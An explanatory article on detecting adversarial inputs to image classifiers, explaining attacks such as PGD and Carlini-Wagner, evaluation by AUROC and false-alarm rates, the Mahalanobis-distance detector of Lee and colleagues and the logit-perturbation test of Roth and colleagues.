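# Detecting adversarial inputs with Mahalanobis-distance scores and logit-perturbation tests

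## Adversarial inputs and how detectors are judged

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard example, an image classifier (a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) labels a photograph correctly. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network mislabels the photograph, often with high confidence. Spam filters and malware scanners have the same weakness, although the altered message or program must still serve its purpose and the changes can be noticeable.

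One defense against adversarial inputs is to add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the network's answer, without changing the network itself. One kind of detector computes a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. Another, the logit-perturbation test, adds random noise to the input and records how the network's output scores change. There is evidence for both methods, but critics doubt that they detect adversarial inputs specifically.

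### The size of the change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small budget ε, an altered input x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The definition assumes that a change within this budget cannot alter what the image shows.

Three measures of distance are common. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and note that none matches human perception exactly. They also fooled Inception v3, a large image network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

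Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, each in whichever direction raises the sum, raises it by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of pixel values. In a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, an ε of 8/255 and weights all of size 0.1 give a shift of about 9.6. Random noise of the same size per value typically shifts the sum by only about 0.17, because the changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but the arithmetic explains how a network can withstand noise and still fail under attack.

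Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured a network that correctly classified 96.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. An attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 2.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Features, logits, log-odds and softmax

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The features of an input are its activations at one chosen layer, usually the last before the output. Roth and colleagues write them φ(x). The output layer then gives each class y a raw score, the logit:

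f_y(x) = ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩

In words: multiply each feature by the weight that class y attaches to it, and add up the results. (Many networks also add a constant for each class.) A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_y = exp(f_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The log-odds of two classes is the difference between their logits. If a network gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The log-odds of dog against cat is 3 − 5 = −2, so dog is e^−2, or about 0.135, times as probable as cat. An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to raise this log-odds above zero.

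Logits contain information that probabilities don't. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a class that leads every other class by 10 or by 20 gets a probability of practically 100% either way. Because the output layer is linear, the log-odds of classes z and y depends on the features only along the direction w_z − w_y, so an attack has to move the features along that direction to change it. Moving them in perpendicular directions doesn't affect this log-odds, but may well affect a detector.

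### The two standard attacks

Attackers who can read a network's weights choose how to change an image by computing a gradient rather than by trial and error. The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets more wrong.

With projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker looks for the most confident error possible without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. The attacker starts from a random point within that limit, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats. Roth and colleagues used 20 repetitions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured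 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. This means minimising the squared size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, which shrinks as the logit of the wanted class overtakes the others, until that class leads by a chosen margin, κ. Setting κ to zero produces inputs that the network only just misclassifies, and a larger κ produces confident mistakes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that PGD raises the loss as far as a cap on the change allows, while Carlini-Wagner trades the loss off against the size of the change. A PGD input therefore often sits deep inside the wrong class, while a low-κ Carlini-Wagner input sits just past the decision boundary, so a detector tuned only on PGD inputs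 may do worse on low-κ Carlini-Wagner inputs.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The direct remedy is to make the network itself resistant. In robust training, which most papers call adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image, typically with PGD, and trains the network on the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues showed that this works but lowers accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After robust training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The network also had to be much larger than one that only handles clean images. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

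Later work has reduced the accuracy that robust training loses on clean images, but has not eliminated the loss. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robustly trained models with ordinary ones in four benchmark settings. On clean images, the robust models trailed ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. About half the comparisons relied on a closely related design; with exact matches only, the average gap is 4 to 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack.

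PGD training also takes more computing time, because it adds several passes through the network to every training step, but progress here is clearer. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed it at about 6,950 seconds for a modest network on CIFAR-10, against about 2,000 seconds for the simplest single-step version, which was less robust. Some better single-step methods were more robust than plain PGD training and took around 2,600 seconds, though most of these lost some accuracy on clean images.

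Detection seemed to offer a way to avoid these drawbacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, report that after most attempts to classify adversarial inputs correctly had failed, researchers proposed ten detectors in seven papers within about a year. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe detection as a defense used when the model is in use, when the defender controls only the incoming data and can reject or correct it. The trained network is unchanged, so it classifies the clean inputs that the detector accepts as accurately as before.

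In the worst case, detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though raising an alarm seems easier than recovering the right label. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. This classifier would be far too slow to use, but if ε is large, its existence would be surprising because nobody has managed to train one that robust.

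### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker does not know about the detector and tries only to fool the network. A detector-aware attacker tries to fool both, normally by adding the detector's score to the objective that PGD or Carlini-Wagner optimises. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper also considers an intermediate attacker, who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a substitute detector and finds inputs that fool it, because adversarial inputs that work on one model often work on another.

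Detectors can do much worse against an attacker who knows about them. One of the ten detectors was a second neural network trained to tell clean images of handwritten digits from altered ones, and it caught 98% of the inputs from an unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, they got past it every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

Security practice assumes that the attacker knows about the detector. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, stated for cryptography in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that nobody can count on keeping a defence's algorithm secret. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh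 for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker knows its distribution, which is directly relevant to the logit-perturbation test. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

Carlini and colleagues call success against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". Failing this test rules a detector out, but passing it shows little about how the detector will handle the next attack. Their judgement is a little harsh, because some real attackers don't know what defence they face. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a defence for one particular spam filter, whose model outsiders cannot access, calls for a different evaluation from a worst-case study. Results against unaware attackers also show something about what adversarial inputs look like when nobody is trying to hide them, though they cannot support a claim of security.

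The field has largely accepted the stricter standard of testing defences against attacks tailored to them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of proposed defences that their designers tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, although many of those tests were too weak. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that researchers attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, because a weak attack can make a detector look strong.

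### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so neither number means much alone. On CIFAR-10, for example, the digit detector described above and a similar one could reach a 70% detection rate only by flagging 40% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

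Many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. AUROC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. It is convenient for comparisons because researchers don't have to choose a threshold. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for five attacks, first with a detector trained on each attack and then with one trained only on PGD.

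AUROC averages over the whole curve, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the false-alarm rate an operator cares about. One detector might give half of all adversarial inputs a score that no clean input reaches, and be unable to tell the other half from clean inputs. Its AUROC is 75%, and at 1% false alarms it catches about half of the attacks. Another detector's scores might follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for clean and one for adversarial inputs. With the same AUROC of 75%, it catches fewer than 9% of attacks at 1% false alarms.

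The probability that a flagged input is adversarial depends on how rare adversarial inputs are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. If a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate receives a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, it will catch about 99 of those but also flag about 10,000 clean inputs. Only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

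This problem doesn't show up on ordinary test sets. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and a threshold aimed at 2% false alarms. On that test, about 98% of the flags from a detector that caught every attack would be correct. In the stream of a million inputs, only about 1 in 200 would be. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged inputs, since a second automatic check takes much less effort than human review. The detector in the worked example also missed one adversarial input, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

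### Three views of the signals

The dispute over both detectors is about what, if anything, distinguishes adversarial inputs inside the network. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the network would classify them correctly. The Mahalanobis score applies a version of that idea to single inputs by measuring how far their features lie from the training features. Roth and colleagues instead rely on the attacker fitting the change so closely to one exact image that random noise partly undoes it. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that researchers knew of no property intrinsic to adversarial inputs. On that view, a detector detects traces of particular attacks, and an attacker who knows which traces it measures can avoid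 leaving them.

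## The view that adversarial inputs lie far from the training features

On this view, an attacker who forces a wrong answer also pushes the input's features into a region of feature space with few or no training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) make the strongest case for it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance and improved on earlier measures based on the same idea.

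### Earlier measures

Grosse and colleagues supported their claim about distributions with a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data come from the same source. On handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough for the test to distinguish them from clean ones. But the test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. To detect individual adversarial inputs, they retrained the network with an extra output class for them. The retrained network caught more than 80% of adversarial inputs on two of the three datasets, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

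Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, found a way to score single inputs without retraining. They assumed that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Moving along the surface changes what a picture shows. An adversarial change leaves the content alone, so it must push the image off the surface. To measure this, they computed a kernel density in the last hidden layer. For an input x that the network assigns to class t, it is

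K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images x_i of class t

Each training image adds a number close to 1 if its features are near those of x, and close to 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as near.

On CIFAR-10, 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner inputs had a lower density than the clean images they came from. For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, the share was 70.1%. A real detector doesn't have the clean original for comparison, so its task is harder than these shares suggest. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined the density with a measure of how much the network's output varied over 50 runs, each with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 85.54% on CIFAR-10 across all attacks, but only 72.23% on FGSM.

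The two signals gave different results on one attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. When Feinman and colleagues let it run well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the resulting images had a lower density than their originals, meaning their features lay where training data were sparser, but only 4.0% had a more variable output.

Kernel density has a blind spot, however. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, drew an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have equally many neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. What differs is how the neighbours are spread out. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures this by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times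 as many points, and in a solid block eight times as many, which gives dimensions of 2 and 3. Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension from the distances r_1 to r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ_i log( r_i / r_k ) )^−1

If an input has four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is about 10.5. An input off the data surface tends to have neighbours at similar distances, so its estimate is high.

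Ma and colleagues computed this number at every layer of the network and trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to separate adversarial inputs from clean and randomly noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 98.94% for Carlini-Wagner inputs, against 93.77% for Feinman's two signals combined. A detector trained only on the single-step attack still scored 93.32% on Carlini-Wagner inputs. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the measure ineffective against adversarial inputs made using a different network.

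Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality both rely on straight-line distance, which treats a one-unit shift the same in every direction. But a one-unit shift is far more unusual in a direction where the training features hardly vary than in one where they vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this.

### From softmax to Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues began with a link between softmax and an older statistical model, Gaussian discriminant analysis. In this model, the features of each class c form a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions, around the class mean μ_c. The covariance matrix Σ describes the shape of the cloud, meaning how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. Lee and colleagues used the version with a tied covariance, in which every class has the same Σ. The probability density of the features φ in class c is then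 proportional to

exp( −½ (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) )

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c for these features: multiply the density by how common the class is, P(c), and divide by the total over all classes. The term −½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ doesn't depend on the class, so it appears in every part of the fraction and cancels. What remains is

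P(c | φ) = exp(w_c · φ + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · φ + b_k)

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log P(c). This is exactly a softmax output layer, with one weight vector and one constant for each class. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms wouldn't cancel and the boundaries between classes would be curved.

Gaussian classes with a tied covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse is false. For example, suppose a single non-negative feature has density e^−x in class A and 2e^−2x in class B. Neither density is close to Gaussian, but the log-odds of B against A is log 2 − x, which is linear in x, so a softmax layer can represent the two classes perfectly. According to University of Toronto lecture slides, the Gaussian model needs stronger assumptions than logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, and is better if they are true.

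Softmax training doesn't guarantee Gaussian features, because the loss depends on the features only through the logits, and the term that cancelled doesn't affect the probabilities. Lee and colleagues cautiously wrote that the features of a trained network "might" also follow the Gaussian model. The derivation is a reason to try fitting that model, but experiments have to show whether the fit is useful.

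### The score

The fit uses only the training data and leaves the network as it is. With N training images, N_c of them in class c, the estimated mean of each class is the average of its features:

μ̂_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ(x_i), summed over the images of class c

The tied covariance averages the spread around the class means over all images:

Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_i (φ(x_i) − μ̂_c)(φ(x_i) − μ̂_c)ᵀ, where i runs over the images of class c

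The score of a new input is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ̂_c)

A score near zero means the input lies close to some class, and a strongly negative score means it is far from all of them. Under the Gaussian model, the score is twice the log density in the nearest class, plus a constant.

Tying the covariance provides more data for estimating it. The last layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features, so one covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct numbers. A tied matrix uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while a separate matrix for each class would use only 5,000. But tying assumes that every class has the same covariance, which may well be false. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) calls this assumption unreasonable because it conflicts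 with what researchers know about how trained networks arrange their features. Later work has tried to improve the Gaussian fit.

To check their model, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance. This was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). But comparing the distances to two class means cancels the quadratic term they share, so the result shows that the means and covariance give good boundaries between classes. It is little evidence that the distances themselves are meaningful, which a detector needs them to be.

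In another test, they gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 a mixture of images from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The Mahalanobis score separated the two sets better than the highest softmax probability or the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean did.

### An example with two classes

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0). Both classes have variance 1 in the first feature and 0.04 in the second, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. The formulas above give the first class a logit of 0 everywhere and the second class a logit of 4 times the first feature, minus 8, so the second feature affects neither logit.

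| Features | Softmax probability of the first class | Squared distance to the nearest mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of the first class | 99.97% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 99.97% | 25 |
| (2, 0), on the decision boundary | 50% | 4 |

The softmax output at (0, 1) is the same as at the centre of the first class, but (0, 1) lies five standard deviations from the mean in the second feature, where training examples practically never occur. The point on the boundary between the classes is ambiguous, yet it is only two standard deviations from either mean.

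*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies Mahalanobis distance to software agents and shows that, under the Gaussian assumption, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to calculate how rare a given distance is. With two features, about 13.5% of a class's examples have a squared distance from the mean greater than 4, and only about 1 in 270,000 have one greater than 25.

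Softmax confidence misses this because it reflects how much closer an input is to one class than to the other, and an input can be far from both. In the Gaussian model with equally common classes, the log-odds of the first class against the second is half the difference between the two squared distances. The squared distances are 25 and 41 at (0, 1) and 0 and 16 at (0, 0), so the log-odds is 8 at both points. Softmax confidence indicates which known class fits best, assuming that one of them fits, while the Mahalanobis score measures whether any of them does.

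To move an input at (0, 0) into the toy network's second class, an attacker has to push the first feature past 2. If the attack lands at (2.1, 0), the squared distance to the nearer mean is only 3.61. About one clean input in six lies further out, so a detector that flagged the attack would flag those inputs too. If the attack also disturbs the second feature and lands at (2.1, 0.6), the squared distance is 12.61, which fewer than 1 in 500 clean inputs exceed. The detector therefore relies on a shift in the second feature, which does not help the attacker change the class.

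*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* hypothesizes that, in real networks, the signal useful for detection lies in directions that don't matter for classification. An attacker has a reason to leave those directions undisturbed only if they know about the detector.

Detection is harder in a real network than an example with two features suggests. Averaged over the training images, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to its own class mean always equals the number of features, whether or not the features are Gaussian. With 512 features, the average is therefore 512, and if the features are Gaussian, the standard deviation is 32. An attack that adds only 25 to the squared distance would be hard to distinguish from this normal variation. For the score to work in a real network, an attack has to shift the features in many directions at once, or by a large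 amount in a few.

### Input pre-processing and several layers

Lee and colleagues added two steps to the basic score. In the first, they change the input slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x M(x))

Here ∇_x M(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values. Each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, which brings the input closer to its nearest class. The calculation is the same as in FGSM, with the opposite aim, and is unrelated to the random noise in the logit-perturbation test. It helps only if it raises the scores of clean inputs more than those of abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues relied on experiments to support this condition and chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

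The method also computes a score at several depths in the network. In layer ℓ, it averages each feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image) down to a single number, fits class means and a tied covariance, and computes a score M_ℓ. Scores from early layers worked better than the last layer's score for some kinds of abnormal input, including images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The final score is a weighted sum, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

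Lee and colleagues estimated the means and covariances from clean training data alone, but set the weights α_ℓ by training a logistic regression on labelled examples that included adversarial inputs, and tuned ε on the same examples. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) therefore classify the method as supervised in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*.

Feinman and colleagues had objected to an earlier detector on similar grounds, since training on generated attacks covers only some of the possible attacks, although their own combined detector was also trained on adversarial inputs. The objection still applies to Lee's score, as the DeepFool results below show, but less strongly, because one weight per layer can't fit the quirks of an attack nearly as closely as a whole neural network can.

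Lee and colleagues measured how much each step helps a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 tell SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the highest softmax probability caught 32.47% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score caught 54.51%. Adding pre-processing to the basic score raised this to 92.26%, adding several layers instead gave 91.45%, and adding both gave 96.42%. Much of the performance therefore comes from the additions. House numbers are out-of-distribution inputs, however, and the gains on adversarial inputs may differ.

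### Results on adversarial inputs

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on two image networks, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They attacked the test images with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.67% to 23.98% under FGSM and to below 1% under the other three. Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on clean, noisy and adversarial versions of a random 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. The attacks targeted only the network, so the results apply to an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

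They ran the comparison in two ways. In one, they fitted and tested the detector on the same attack. In the other, they fitted it only on FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks, and tested it on all four. The table gives the AUROC in percent for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The kernel density detector also takes the highest softmax probability as an input.

| Attack tested | Kernel density, fitted on same attack | Kernel density, fitted on FGSM | Local intrinsic dimensionality, fitted on same attack | Local intrinsic dimensionality, fitted on FGSM | Mahalanobis, fitted on same attack | Mahalanobis, fitted on FGSM |
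|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.21 | 83.51 | 99.69 | 99.69 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| BIM | 82.28 | 16.16 | 96.28 | 95.38 | 99.57 | 98.91 |
| DeepFool | 81.07 | 76.80 | 88.51 | 71.86 | 91.57 | 78.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.93 | 56.30 | 82.23 | 77.53 | 95.84 | 93.90 |

(The two FGSM figures for kernel density ought to agree, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why they differ.)

The clearest gain is on Carlini-Wagner inputs, where the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.84% against 82.23% for local intrinsic dimensionality. Carlini-Wagner changes are so small that a high score here is more impressive than one on FGSM. Across both networks, all three datasets and all four attacks, the Mahalanobis detector beat local intrinsic dimensionality in 23 of the 24 comparisons where it was fitted on the attack it was tested on. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where it scored 83.41%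 against 85.14%.

Fitting the detector on FGSM alone only slightly lowered its AUROC against BIM and Carlini-Wagner, which supports the claim that different attacks push features away from the training data in similar ways. Against DeepFool, the AUROC dropped from 91.57% to 78.06% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 95.73% to 72.20% on the SVHN ResNet, where the kernel density detector reached 84.30%. It didn't drop at all on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. A likely reason for the drops is that FGSM and DeepFool disturb different layers of the ResNet, so weights suited to one attack are wrong for the other, but the AUROC figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

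Kernel density's 16.16% on BIM means it mostly ranked BIM inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Ma and colleagues had found the same reversal with Feinman's variability signal. After training on the single-step attack, it scored 2.65% on the version of BIM that runs well past the decision boundary. They suggested that such inputs lie so deep inside the wrong class that the network's output varies less than on clean images. The highest softmax probability would mislead a detector in the same way. The Mahalanobis detector doesn't use the network's confidence, and it scored 98.91% on BIM.

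If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.84% would mean catching about 55% of attacks at 1% false alarms, and the 78.06% for DeepFool with weights fitted on FGSM would mean catching about 11%. Real score distributions have other shapes, so these are rough estimates. In the paper's introduction, Lee and colleagues report 82.9% and 95.8% for the Carlini-Wagner comparison as detection rates at 5% false alarms. These nearly match the AUROC figures in the table, so one of the two labels is probably a mistake.

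The choice of network also matters. Local intrinsic dimensionality reached an AUROC of 98.94% on Carlini-Wagner inputs from CIFAR-10 in Ma's experiments but only 82.23% in Lee's. Ma and colleagues used a 12-layer network with 84.56% accuracy on clean images and measured every layer, while Lee and colleagues used a more accurate ResNet and measured only the ends of its blocks. They also generated the attacks with different software. A detector's AUROC, including those Lee reports, therefore applies to the particular network and attack settings used to measure it.

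### Unfamiliar images and small training sets

If the score measures distance from the training data, it should also flag unfamiliar images that nobody has altered, and it does. Lee and colleagues compared it with ODIN, a leading method at the time, which rescales the softmax probabilities and slightly perturbs the input before scoring. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector caught 91.4% of photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings at a 5% false-alarm rate, while ODIN caught 41.2%. The Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in every pairing of training data and unfamiliar data that they tested.

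Those results come from detectors tuned on examples of the unfamiliar images. When Lee and colleagues tuned on FGSM inputs instead, the detection rate for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet stayed at 91.4%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and shown house numbers, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, still above ODIN's 12.2%. Adversarial inputs are thus similar enough to unfamiliar ones to replace them in tuning for some networks but not all.

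Lee and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on good training data, since its means and covariance come from that data. They trained ResNets on subsets of CIFAR-10 with as few as 5,000 images, and on versions in which up to 40% of the labels were random. The Mahalanobis score detected adversarial inputs better than local intrinsic dimensionality in all of these tests.

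## The view that adversarial inputs are unstable under random noise

The Mahalanobis score depends on where an input's features lie, while the logit-perturbation test measures how the logits respond to random noise. Many developers add noise during training so that networks give steady answers on slightly noisy pictures, so the logits of a clean photograph should barely move. Roth and colleagues conjecture that an attacker's change is more fragile. Common attacks fit the change to one exact image, and noise disrupts that fit, so the logits move back towards the true class.

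But noise alone rarely restores the right label. When Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class, but the true class never became the most probable. They therefore measure which way noise moves the logits and compare this with how it moves the logits of clean images.

### The test step by step

Let y be the class that the network predicts for an input x. For any other class z, the log-odds f_z(x) − f_y(x) is negative, because y has the highest logit. The defender adds a noise vector η to the input and measures how far the log-odds moves:

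g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

A positive value means that z has gained on y. Raw gains are hard to compare across pairs of classes. Cats and dogs look alike, so a network's log-odds between them may swing widely even on clean images, while the log-odds between dogs and trucks may hardly move. The defender therefore standardises the gains. Before using the detector, the defender adds noise to clean training images of class y and records the mean gain μ_{y,z} and the standard deviation σ_{y,z} for each other class z. The score of a new input is its standardised gain, averaged over many noise draws:

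ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average over η of ( g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z} ) / σ_{y,z}

Roth and colleagues expect μ_{y,z} to be slightly above zero, because noise tends to make a network slightly less confident in a correct answer. The σ in the formula includes the variation between noise draws, most of which averages out in the score, so the scores of clean images vary less than σ suggests. The score is therefore not an exact count of standard deviations, and the defender has to set the thresholds from data.

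Each ordered pair of classes has its own threshold τ_{y,z}. The detector flags the input if at least one class z reaches its threshold:

ḡ_{y,z}(x) ≥ τ_{y,z}

CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 999,000. The thresholds have to be strict because crossing any one of them flags the image. If each of the nine comparisons for a CIFAR-10 image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 8.6% of clean images.

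The defender can also correct the label by picking the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. The predicted class counts as zero in this comparison, so the label stays the same if no other class reaches its threshold. Roth and colleagues got better corrections by training a logistic regression for each predicted class on PGD inputs, with the scores of all the other classes as features.

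They describe the basic test as independent of any particular attack. This is true of the means and standard deviations, which come from clean images alone, but they chose the thresholds on a held-out set of clean and adversarial images, to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below 1%.

### An example with a dog and a cat

Suppose someone has altered a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it "dog", with logits of 10 for dog, 6 for cat and 1 for truck. The defender runs the network on many noisy copies, and the logits average 8, 7.5 and 1. The log-odds of cat against dog has moved from −4 to −0.5, so cat has gained 3.5. On clean dog images, cat gains 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The score is

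(3.5 − 0.5) / 0.75 = 4.0

With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image.

Truck has also gained 2 on dog, although its own logit has not changed. If truck gains an average of 0.5 on clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 1, its score is 1.5, below the same threshold. Only cat exceeds its threshold, so the corrected label is "cat". Dog still has the highest average logit under noise, so a defender who just added noise and read off the new label would have answered "dog".

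For a clean dog photograph, the gap might move by 0.6. The score is then (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.75, or about 0.13, and the image passes.

Standardisation matters because a gain of 3.5 is not suspicious in itself. If the network were so unsure about cats and dogs that cat gained 2 on average on clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the altered photograph would score only 1.0 and pass.

Using logits also makes the effect of noise easier to detect than it would be from probabilities. Suppose the attacker pushes the image much deeper into the wrong class, with logits of 30 for dog and 20 for cat, and noise moves them to 27 and 22. The probability of dog falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, which is easy to miss, while the log-odds falls from 10 to 5.

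### Why noise should weaken an attack

Because the logits are weighted sums of the features, the gain can also be written as

g_{y,z}(x, η) = ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x + η) − φ(x)⟩

The test therefore measures only how far noise moves the features along the weight difference w_z − w_y. The Mahalanobis score covers all directions, so it can flag an input that the noise test passes, though the reverse can also happen.

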